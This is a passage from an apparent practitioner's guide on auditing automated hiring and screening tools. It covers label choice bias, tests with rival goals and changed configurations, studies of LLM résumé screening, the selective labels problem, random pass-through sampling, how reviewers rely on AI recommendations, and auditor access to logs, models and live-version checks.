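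Vendors sometimes answer such criticism by adding more data to the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that this can make a tool worse. Suppose a tool predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime, and two people have the same number of past arrests. One lives in a heavily policed area, where it takes fewer offences to build up that record, so she has probably committed fewer than the other person. Adding her address to the model correctly raises her predicted chance of arrest but wrongly implies a higher chance of crime. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a vendor's report that new data improved accuracy, unless the vendor measured accuracy on the ideal outcome, which in this example is crime rather than arrests.

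### Cases on which rival goals disagree

An auditor who can submit test cases can build them so that the stated goal and a rival goal favour different applicants.

Suppose the insurer says its call-centre tool selects applicants who will stay in the job, but the auditor suspects it selects applicants who will sell well. The auditor writes 40 pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant has had a few long jobs and has ordinary sales figures, while the other has had many short jobs and has excellent sales figures. The auditor adds 20 pairs in which one applicant has both longer jobs and better sales figures than the other.

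| Applicant the tool prefers in the 40 conflict pairs | In the 20 other pairs | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one with long spells, in 33 | The better one, in 19 | Consistent with the stated goal |
| The one with high sales, in 33 | The better one, in 19 | The tool favours sales over staying |
| Each about half the time | The better one, in 19 | The tool gives weight to both |
| Each about half the time | Each about half the time | The tool measures neither |

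If the tool chose at random, it would pick a given type of applicant in 33 or more of the 40 pairs about twice in 100,000 tests.

The test depends on the auditor correctly judging which applicant would stay and which would sell. The insurer's staff records are the best evidence for this. The auditor should also vary the details across pairs so that no single job title or keyword decides them all.

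The format of the test should match how the organisation uses the tool. A model that scores applications one at a time may weigh them differently when it ranks several together. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) checks for this in a study of technology freelancers. In its main analysis, a language model scores invented profiles individually for a project, and in a second version, the model ranks them in groups of three.

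A clear result still leaves other explanations open, such as a preference for older applicants, who tend to have had longer jobs.

### Changing the configuration

An auditor who can change a tool's settings can also run the same applications through it under different settings. If a setting matters, changing it should change the selections accordingly.

Suppose the warehouse company prompts a language model to give more weight to practical experience than to formal qualifications. The auditor runs the same 400 applications through several versions of the prompt and counts how many of the 40 shortlisted names change.

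| Version of the prompt | Names that change |
| --- | --- |
| Original text, run again | 2 |
| Same meaning in different words | 4 |
| Preference removed | 5 |
| Preference reversed | 5 |

The first two rows measure how much the shortlist changes for reasons unrelated to the preference. Reversing the preference changes hardly any more names than rewording it, so the instruction has little effect on this shortlist. If the reversal had changed 20 names, the auditor would check whether the newcomers had more qualifications and less experience than the people they replaced. A large change in the wrong direction would suggest that the model was misapplying the instruction.

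An instruction may have no effect because the model ignores it, because a filter has already removed everyone it would affect, or because the most experienced applicants are also the best qualified. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by adding conflict cases, such as experienced applicants with weaker qualifications, and switching off the filters.

The equivalent for a predictive tool is to retrain the model with a different target variable, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. These tests should run on a copy of the tool so that no real applicants are rejected because of an experimental setting.

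The job description is also part of the configuration, and swapping it is a simple test. Webster, in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted three résumés to 13 versions of eight public AI platforms. The résumés belonged to a finance manager, a human resources (HR) manager, and a call-centre manager who was applying for a senior job in fraud prevention. He had each version rate every résumé for all three jobs. For the HR job, the faster version of ChatGPT gave the HR manager 83 out of 100, the call-centre manager 61 and the finance manager 24. The faster version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. A company using that version of Grok could have completely rewritten its job description with little effect on the scores.

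### Do language models pick the better candidate?

Webster's test is easy to pass, because the wrong résumé came from a different profession. Employers more often need to choose between fairly similar candidates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built résumé pairs for which the right answer is known.

They listed the required and preferred qualifications in 186 real job descriptions. For each job, they had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows how often five of them chose the better candidate. The ranges cover résumés written by two language models.

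| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most mistakes were refusals to choose. The typical model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors, although the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 65%. A refusal does little harm if a recruiter then reads both applications, but if the employer's software forces a decision, the better candidate may lose.

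Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of résumés with equal qualifications but different signals of race or sex. The right answer was to decline to choose, but most models did so less than 90% of the time. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models would probably score higher. But accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers started from real résumés. The pairs were also easy in that the better candidate had everything the other had and something more. Real candidates usually have different strengths, so the right answer depends on what the employer wants. The test measures whether a model follows a job description, which may list the wrong requirements.

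Two later studies found that the choice can depend on things unrelated to the candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that all four models it tested chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. When the stronger one came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more often than not. An auditor who reports only an average over both orders would miss this, because a model that picks the stronger candidate 45% of the time in one order and 85% in the other still averages 65%.

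Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, kept each candidate's qualifications the same and changed the wording, structure and polish of the résumé. The best of their six set-ups, which used Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.781 for identifying the stronger candidate, but changes in presentation reversed 29.6% of its decisions. Mistral 7B scored 0.644, and the changes reversed 41.4% of its decisions. These are small open models, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that many products use. An auditor could run the same test on any of them with the employer's own job descriptions.

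### Tools that look fair because they barely discriminate between applications

A tool that gives everyone nearly the same score will show almost no gap between groups. Webster found an example in the faster version of Grok. He submitted each of his three résumés under 18 names that signalled different races and sexes, and compared the scores with those of a copy without a name. For the finance and HR résumés, Grok's average score for every group exactly matched the nameless copy's score. On an ordinary bias test, it would have looked like one of the fairest tools in the study.

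He then had the platforms rate two people from the service industry for the job of finance director. Neither had relevant experience, but one résumé was full of financial terms used in absurd ways, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave the ordinary résumé 15 and the other 92. The slower version of Mistral's LeChat gave them 10 and 89.5. The faster versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

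Webster concludes that Grok appeared neutral because it could not evaluate candidates. That goes a little too far, because a score of 15 shows that Grok could reject somebody. Grok is better described as responding to vocabulary, and all three original résumés contained enough business language to score well. The study used only a few résumés and the free versions available in mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about Grok today.

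An auditor should run both kinds of test on the same tool, because a small gap between groups is reassuring only if the tool also gives clearly different scores to good and bad applications. The auditor should have people who know the job confirm which applications are good. Webster had three recruitment professionals score his résumés, and although their scores differed, they ranked the résumés in the same order.

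### When the test data are biased

When auditors invent pairs of applicants, they set the right answer in advance. For real applicants, they often use past human decisions as the right answer, and those decisions may be discriminatory. A tool that copies them will look accurate, and its errors may look evenly spread across groups.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) measured this with data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to American employers. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, although the two groups had comparable skills and experience. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate its recruiters' decisions.

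They compared false positive rates. The false positive rate here is the share of applicants the model selects among those who should not have had a callback. If the rate is higher for young applicants, the model is more lenient towards them.

Their invented example shows how biased decisions distort this measure. According to the employers' decisions, 100 young and 100 older applicants should not have had a callback. The model selects 30 of the young applicants and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points.

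Now suppose that 20 young applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 older applicants missed out on callbacks because of theirs. The model selected 15 from each group. Once the auditor corrects the record, the 15 young applicants count as false positives and the 15 older ones no longer do.

| | Should not have had a callback | Selected anyway | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
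| Young, original record | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, original record | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Young, corrected record | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected record | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The gap is now about 31 points. The model's selections are the same in both halves of the table.

In the real data, Sariola and colleagues first applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. A random forest model then seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points. When the researchers also corrected the test data, the same model favoured young applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network with the same remedy favoured them by 9.5 points on the corrected data, which is the hidden disparity of about 10% that the paper reports.

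The correction relies on the experiment's design. Employers received comparable applications from both age groups, so the two groups should have had equal callback rates. From this the researchers could work out how many decisions to change, but not which ones. They estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback and aimed to change the decisions where the effect was largest. However, the algorithm printed in the paper changes the decisions for the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect, so anyone who reuses the method should check the code.

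The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC of about 0.58 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The exact size of the disparity therefore matters less than the change of direction in the random forest.

An auditor working with an employer's real records cannot assume that callback rates should be equal, because the groups may differ in experience. Comparing groups at equal scores can also mislead if the outcome measure is biased. Suppose a warehouse company uses supervisors' ratings as its ideal outcome, and supervisors rate women 5 points too low. If men and women with the same score receive the same ratings, the tool passes, even though the women perform 5 points better.

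The auditor can check whether the ratings agree with outcomes that depend less on one person's opinion, such as errors in packing orders. In hiring, any such comparison also leaves out the applicants the tool rejected, since they have no job performance to measure.

### Who decides what the tool should select for

The label-choice procedure begins with an ideal outcome that somebody has to choose. Obermeyer and colleagues saw some sense in using cost as the target. The extra-care programme existed partly to save money, and a hospital might reasonably want to enrol the patients who would otherwise become most expensive. If the hospital had openly chosen that goal, the tool would have served it well, and critics would have had to argue against the goal itself.

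The organisation has a good claim to choose the goal because it runs the programme or employs the staff, and it answers for the results. An auditor who substitutes their own preference is no longer testing whether the tool does its job. But an organisation that sees a bad result can redefine the goal to match whatever the tool predicts, which makes it impossible for the tool to fail. The auditor can prevent this by getting the goal in writing before the analysis begins and comparing it with the stated purpose in the objective record.

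The law also limits the choice. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The prison system used size as a stand-in for strength, and the rule excluded many women. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues compare this to label choice bias, because the prison system could have tested strength directly.

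People who do the work can often describe the ideal outcome better than managers can. For a project on emergency triage, the playbook's researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then turned the list into diagnoses and test results that they could find in the hospital's records. The discussion also led the team to concentrate on missed cases, because a missed emergency can kill while an unnecessary early assessment does little harm.

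The people the tool scores also have a claim, which is strongest when they cannot go elsewhere. A job applicant can try another employer, but a family in Allegheny County cannot choose a different child-welfare agency. One health plan described in the playbook included patients on the committee that wrote its rules for buying and using algorithms. Patients might value relief from pain or fewer trips to hospital, which neither cost nor a count of diagnoses measures well.

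When these groups disagree, the auditor can run the test once for each outcome they propose. A hospital choosing among the three retrained models would see what share of the highest-risk group would be Black under each one (14%, 21% or 27%), and how much illness and spending each choice would cover. The hospital would still have to decide which patients the programme was for.

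## Checking the cases that no human saw

Whichever outcome an organisation chooses as its goal, it can usually measure that outcome only for the cases its tool let through. Recruiters cannot solve this by being more careful, because they never open the applications the tool removed.

### Why accuracy on the passed cases misleads

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which cases have a known outcome. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they return for the hearing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, lending and financial audits.

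The problem affects two common measures of accuracy differently:

precision = suitable cases passed ÷ all cases passed

recall = suitable cases passed ÷ all suitable cases

An organisation can work out precision from its own records. Recall also requires the number of suitable cases among those the tool removed, which nobody knows.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on 959 proposals to an Indian funding programme. One tool applied keyword rules, and the other used a language model to assess whether each proposal fitted the programme. A committee had judged every proposal, so the researchers could count each tool's misses.

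| | Keyword rules | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals passed | 370 | 244 |
| Of these, selected by the committee | 255 | 148 |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |
| Committee's choices that the tool removed | 68 of 323 | 175 of 323 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |

If the agency had screened with the language model and checked only the 244 proposals it passed, the tool would have looked slightly worse than the keyword rules. The agency would not have known that it had lost more than half of the proposals its committee wanted. Part of that loss may come from fixed rules the researchers added to exclude proposals containing certain phrases.

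*Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) found the opposite order in a simulation with 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs. A keyword filter had a recall of 0.45, while software that compared meanings reached 0.92. An auditor therefore can't assume that one type of software misses fewer people than the other.

The same gap in the data affects comparisons between groups. A tool could remove 30% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women and still have equal precision for both. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that calculating such disparities from selective labels requires further assumptions.

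### Letting some removed cases through at random

An organisation can obtain the missing outcomes by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases its tool would have removed. The software mixes these cases, unmarked, with the others so that reviewers treat them all alike. Because the sample is random, it represents everyone the tool would have removed. In hiring, the auditor gets the recruiter's opinion of the sampled applicants and, if they can go on to be interviewed and hired, also learns how they perform.

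Suppose 10,000 people apply to a large employer, and its tool passes 2,000 and removes 8,000. Recruiters review 200 of the removed applications, drawn at random, and find 20 suitable applicants:

share suitable = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

estimated number missed = 10% of 8,000 = 800

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 4.2 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore 5.8% to 14.2% of the 8,000, or roughly 470 to 1,130 people. If 600 of the 2,000 passed applicants are suitable, the tool misses 800 of 1,400 suitable applicants, or about 57%. Across the 95% range, that share could be from 44% to 65%.

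The tool is still better than chance, since 30% of the people it passes are suitable, compared with 10% of those it removes. It misses so many suitable people because it removes four times as many people as it passes. Reviewing 800 removed applications instead of 200 would halve the margin of error. If the recruiters had found nobody suitable among the 200, the tool could still have missed up to about 120 people.

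Reviewers apply their own objective when they judge whether an applicant is suitable. Recruiters who also prefer unbroken careers will find few suitable people among the applicants the tool removed for having gaps. The auditor should therefore agree on the ideal outcome with the organisation before anyone reads the sample.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when few of the removed applicants are suitable. If the recruiters recognise every suitable applicant but also wrongly approve 5% of the unsuitable ones, about half of the 20 approvals are errors, and the estimate of missed applicants falls from 800 to about 420. A second reviewer can show how often such judgements differ.

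### When random pass-through is impossible

**Blind second review.** After an employer has filled a vacancy, reviewers can still read a random sample of the applications the tool removed, mixed with ones it passed, without seeing its scores. This is weaker than random pass-through because it yields only opinions. In medicine, such review may be the only option. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses experts' judgements of what would have happened and evaluates these cases separately from those with a known outcome. An auditor should likewise keep reviewers' opinions separate from observed outcomes.

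Some human screeners are stricter than others. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two recruiters. The strict one passes 200, of whom 60 prove suitable, and the lenient one passes 300, of whom 80 do. The lenient recruiter's extra 100 applicants include 20 suitable people, so about a fifth of borderline applicants are suitable. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have passed everyone the strict one did.

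*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied this idea to a large American company that assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were turning away equally good applicants.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the method cannot assess applicants whom every reviewer would reject. A tool with one cut-off also has no more lenient version to compare it with. An auditor can sometimes use a past change of cut-off instead. The warehouse company raised its cut-off from 60 to 70 in March, so it has outcomes for earlier applicants who scored between 60 and 69. Those outcomes are a reasonable guide to the people it now screens out in that range, provided the mix of applicants has not changed. They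 are little help in judging applicants who score 40.

**Bounds.** If the auditor knows nothing about the 8,000 removed applicants, anywhere from none to all of them could be suitable, so the tool's miss rate could be anything from zero to 93%. If the auditor assumes that removed applicants are no more likely to be suitable than passed ones, at most 30% of them are suitable and the miss rate is at most 80%. These ranges are too wide to show whether the tool works well, but they are useful for testing a vendor's claim. A vendor that says its tool misses 5% of suitable applicants needs evidence about the removed ones to support that figure.

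Getting a single number from the same records takes stronger assumptions, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two. Among cases with the same recorded details, those with a known outcome must resemble those without one, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. A tool with a fixed cut-off breaks the second assumption, because nobody below the cut-off has a known outcome. A model can still predict how those people would have done, but the records contain no outcomes for similar people to check the prediction against.

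These assumptions are more plausible for human screeners, who are less consistent. Li and colleagues relied on them to compare the company's recruiters with two algorithms, estimating how many of the people each method selected would be hired. One algorithm picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other also gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, so that the company would learn about kinds of people it rarely interviewed.

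| Who selects | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm that picks the best predictions | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploring would gradually fill in missing outcomes, but it would modestly reduce the share hired. An audit would still need a random sample, because the people chosen by exploring do not represent everyone the company would otherwise reject.

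### Field experiments on algorithmic shortlists

For research, a few employers have interviewed people chosen by an algorithm alongside people chosen by humans. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and approved the roughly 800 whose estimated chance of getting an offer was at least 10%. The experiment then randomly assigned each of the 800, with equal odds, either to get an interview automatically or to go through the company's usual screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

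About half of the 800 would have got an interview anyway. Another 30% were candidates whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected. When these candidates got interviews, 37% passed. Cowgill estimates that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. The company had been turning away good engineers, and it could not have learned this from its ordinary records.

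The experiment measures what the screeners missed. It provides much less evidence about what the algorithm missed, because the draw gave no interviews to the roughly 39,000 applicants the algorithm had not approved. To measure a tool's misses, an auditor has to run the draw on the cases the tool removed.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four researchers are affiliated. Its software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. In one experiment, the researchers randomly split 1,108 applicants who had completed this interview into two groups. Recruiters saw the report for one group, and only the résumé and an automated résumé score for the other. They shortlisted applicants from each group, and hiring managers then interviewed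 those applicants without knowing which group they came from.

Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others, a gap of 17.5 percentage points with a 95% range of about 1 to 34. The other experiment compared the full hiring process with and without the software interview, for 34,493 applicants to one job. The gap was 20 points, but each shortlist had only 35 people, and the range includes zero.

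An outside developer checked 60 of the interviews without seeing the software's ratings. The developer agreed with 96% of the ratings and was stricter in all the remaining cases, so the check found no skill that the software had missed. However, about three-quarters of the applicants invited to the software interview in the second experiment never completed it. Recruiters could shortlist these people but in practice did not consider them. An auditor should count such applicants among the removed cases, even though the tool never scored them.

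Auditors can use later careers to measure outcomes for people an employer did not select. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently score the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting whether people had jobs and how senior those jobs were. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI scores.

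This approach avoids much of the selective labels problem, since people have careers whether or not this employer hired them. But it measures success with other employers, who have their own objectives and biases. A tool could predict their choices well and still select the wrong people for a particular job.

### What reviewers do with a filtered list

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to correct a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines how this worked at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way of choosing candidates, Kaya and Bogers calculated women's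 impact ratio, which is the proportion of women chosen from the available CVs divided by the proportion of men chosen.

| How candidates were chosen | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- |
| Software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates from the recommended list | 0.79 |
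| Of these, candidates from the recruiters' later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest lists. The data support a weaker conclusion, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the recommendations, often according to its difficulty and industry. They checked the recommendations for 37,070 vacancies and skipped them for 21,695. The software's own ratio was 0.710 for the checked vacancies and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones. The checked vacancies therefore had an advantage of about 0.03 from the start, and the difference between the two groups of recruiters is only 0.04. Hiding the recommendations for a random half of vacancies would be a much better test.

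Jobindex also differs from most screening tools because its recruiters could search the whole database. Those searches produced the most balanced selections, but recruiters cannot make them when a tool removes applicants before anyone sees them.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people closely followed biased recommendations. The 528 participants read five résumés for a job and chose three. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two white and two from another racial group. Without recommendations, participants favoured each group about equally often. When the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, participants favoured those candidates 91% of the time. Some participants who rated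 the recommendations as poor still followed them.

Participants had four minutes for each choice and no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so a recommendation could break the tie. They were also members of the public, though hiring experience made no clear difference.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants relied only weakly on the AI. Even when it clearly preferred one of two applicants, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were as likely to follow a version that used gender and nationality as one that ignored both. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, but even weak reliance on the version that used gender, which favoured men, was enough to make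 them favour men.

Cowgill's screeners also moved towards the algorithm's choices. They agreed with it on 60% of the candidates it had approved when they did not know its choice, and on 85% when they did. Agreeing had no consequences, since the candidates they were told about would be interviewed anyway. This influence can also reduce bias. In an earlier field experiment, Avery found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

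An auditor can measure how much the tool's recommendations influence reviewers by giving the same cases to two groups and showing the recommendations to only one group. The test should include some cases where the recommendation is wrong, because reviewers who agree with correct recommendations may still miss incorrect ones.

### Cost, consent and fairness

Reading 200 extra applications at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. Interviewing 200 people for an hour each takes 200 hours, plus the applicants' own time. The company in Cowgill's study set its 10% threshold partly based on how many extra interviews its staff could handle. An organisation can save money by having recruiters read the whole sample and then interviewing a smaller random part of it. If it interviews only the people the recruiters liked, it cannot find out whether the recruiters were wrong about the rest.

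It is easier to justify not asking applicants for consent when the random draw can only help them. Cowgill's draw added interviews and took none away, and nobody told the applicants about it. An employer could still say in its job adverts that it reviews some rejected applications at random, without identifying them. It can tell reviewers the same thing, as long as they do not know which applications are in the sample. If the draw requires applicants to take an extra test, they should be able to refuse without harming their application.

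A random draw gives every removed applicant the same chance of an interview, in this case 200 in 8,000, or 2.5%. If the number of interviews is fixed, the draw can be unfair to applicants who passed, because each sampled person takes someone else's place. Adding interviews avoids this. The company Cowgill studied made an offer to everyone who met its standard, so the extra candidates did not displace anyone.

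The employer should also consider the 20 suitable people in the sample for the job. If it uses them to calculate an error rate and then leaves them rejected, it has knowingly repeated the mistake. When the estimate shows that the unread applications probably include hundreds more suitable people, the employer can lower the cut-off and have recruiters read the next group.

Random pass-through is harder to defend when being selected burdens people. A nurse can phone a random sample of patients whom an extra-care tool did not select, and few would object. But a benefits agency that investigates random claimants puts people under suspicion without a reason, and a child-welfare agency that sends investigators to random families may frighten children. In such cases, an auditor should start with a blind review of the existing files and with outcomes that other services already record, such as the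 hospital injuries used to check the Allegheny tool.

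## Getting access to configuration, data and the model

An auditor can read a sample of rejected applications only if the employer provides them. Retraining the model with a different target variable usually requires the vendor's cooperation as well. Access problems can stall an audit long before any statistical problem arises, so the auditor should work out early what to ask for and who has it.

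### Four levels of access

| Access | Questions an auditor can answer | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Does a different name or age change the result? Does the tool follow a stated rule? | Anyone who can submit a case, though only the deploying organisation can test its own settings freely |
| Decision logs | Which groups got through each stage? Which cases did the tool remove, and under which version? | The deploying organisation, or the vendor if it hosts the software |
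| Configuration and documents | What did the organisation ask for? Who changed the cut-off, and why? | The deploying organisation for its filters, prompts and cut-off; the vendor for defaults and hidden instructions |
| Model and training data | Whose past decisions did the model learn from? Would another target variable select different people? | The vendor, except for examples the deploying organisation supplied |

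Suppose hardly anyone over 40 gets through the warehouse company's tool. An auditor who submits paired applications with different school-leaving dates can show that the date changes the result. The auditor could then use the decision logs to find out how many real applicants this affected and when it began. The configuration might contain a filter that rejects people who finished school before 2005. If it doesn't, and the prompt does not mention age, the auditor has a good reason to ask for the model and its training data. Asking in this order leaves the most sensitive request until last, when the vendor can no longer object that simpler evidence would be enough.

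### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. It calls for "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and details of how people use the system.

An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test cases can change the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that queries can prove a fault exists but can't prove there is none without further assumptions.

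Looking inside the model might offer more reassurance. For example, if a classifier could not predict from a chatbot's internal state whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander to users' politics than any set of sample conversations. An auditor could similarly test whether a classifier can predict applicants' ages from a screening tool's internal state. But CVs contain many clues to age, so the classifier would probably succeed, and its success would not prove that the tool uses age in its scores.

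*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the outputs come from the system itself, that the method works regardless of how the system is built, and that it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, because an audit may need more than the minimum.

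For screening tools, documents and training data are probably more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. Many of the techniques that Casper and colleagues want weights for are meant to find rare failures or hidden abilities in large general models, whereas the auditor of a hiring tool more often needs to know the target variable. In the planted-objective experiments, training data also seemed to help auditors more than tools for reading a model's internal state did.

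Source code on its own may add little. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its code, and Casper and colleagues criticise it for giving no evidence. The general claim does need evidence, but it is fair in the case of the bank and the travel company, because they run the same code with different objectives.

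### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Vendors worry that a leak would let competitors copy their products. Applicants could exploit a published list of keywords or weights. The logs also contain personal data about people who never agreed to take part in an audit.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking it away. They could run their own analyses through a suitable interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in this way. Auditors could be bound by the legal safeguards used in financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

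They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is secure and still flexible enough for a rigorous audit. Some harmless-looking requests could let an auditor reconstruct the model, so they propose letting developers contest specific requests before an adjudicator. Supervision may also let the vendor learn which tests the auditor is running, a drawback they do not discuss. And outsiders may be unable to check the results, as with the Pymetrics records.

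They also suggest giving auditors a mock version of the model and data. This suits selection records well, because the auditor can write the analysis using invented applicants, and the employer can then run it on the real ones and share only the resulting table. However, an auditor who never sees the records would not notice if 200 of them were duplicates, so it is worth asking to inspect a small sample with the names removed.

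### Checking that the audited version is the one in use

An organisation may give an auditor a tidied-up copy of its tool, or simply the wrong one. The dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how such a mismatch can look to an outsider. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

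The Vienna court's expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the woman's data, the formula and the value it had given her for each factor. So that the formula could be checked, the company would also list scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. If the disclosed formula could not reproduce those scores, it was not the one the company used.

An auditor of a screening tool can do the same by replaying live cases:

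1. Ask the vendor to fix the audit copy, and only then draw a random sample of real decisions from the logs, so that nobody can prepare the copy for those cases.
2. Submit each original input to the copy with the settings that applied on the day. The input should be the text as the software extracted it.
3. Compare the new scores with the logged ones. Comparing decisions alone would miss changes that do not cross the cut-off.
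4. File the model version, prompt, filters, cut-off and date with the results.

If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, even one mismatch between the copy and the live tool needs an explanation. If 300 randomly chosen cases all match when replayed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two differ on no more than about 1% of cases.

A language model can decide the same case differently on different runs, so the auditor needs to know how much its decisions normally vary before judging whether an audit copy matches the logs. Suppose the auditor runs 300 cases through the live tool twice and 12 decisions change. If the audit copy disagrees with the logs on 15 of 300 cases, the difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance. If it disagrees on 45, something else has probably changed, such as the model, the prompt or the way the software extracts text.

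This check relies on the logs being genuine. With the employer's permission, the auditor can test them by sending a few applications through the ordinary form without warning and then looking for them in the logs. The vendor can also compute a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the auditor can compare the copy with the live version. This comparison is harder when the vendor rents a language model from another company, because the vendor may know only the model's name. Once that company retires the model, nobody can replay the old decisions.

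A match applies only to the tool as it was when checked. Rerunning a fixed set of 100 cases every month takes little effort and can reveal later changes.

### What European law can compel

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a rejected person can sometimes obtain an explanation that a private auditor could not. The law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone, and it gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

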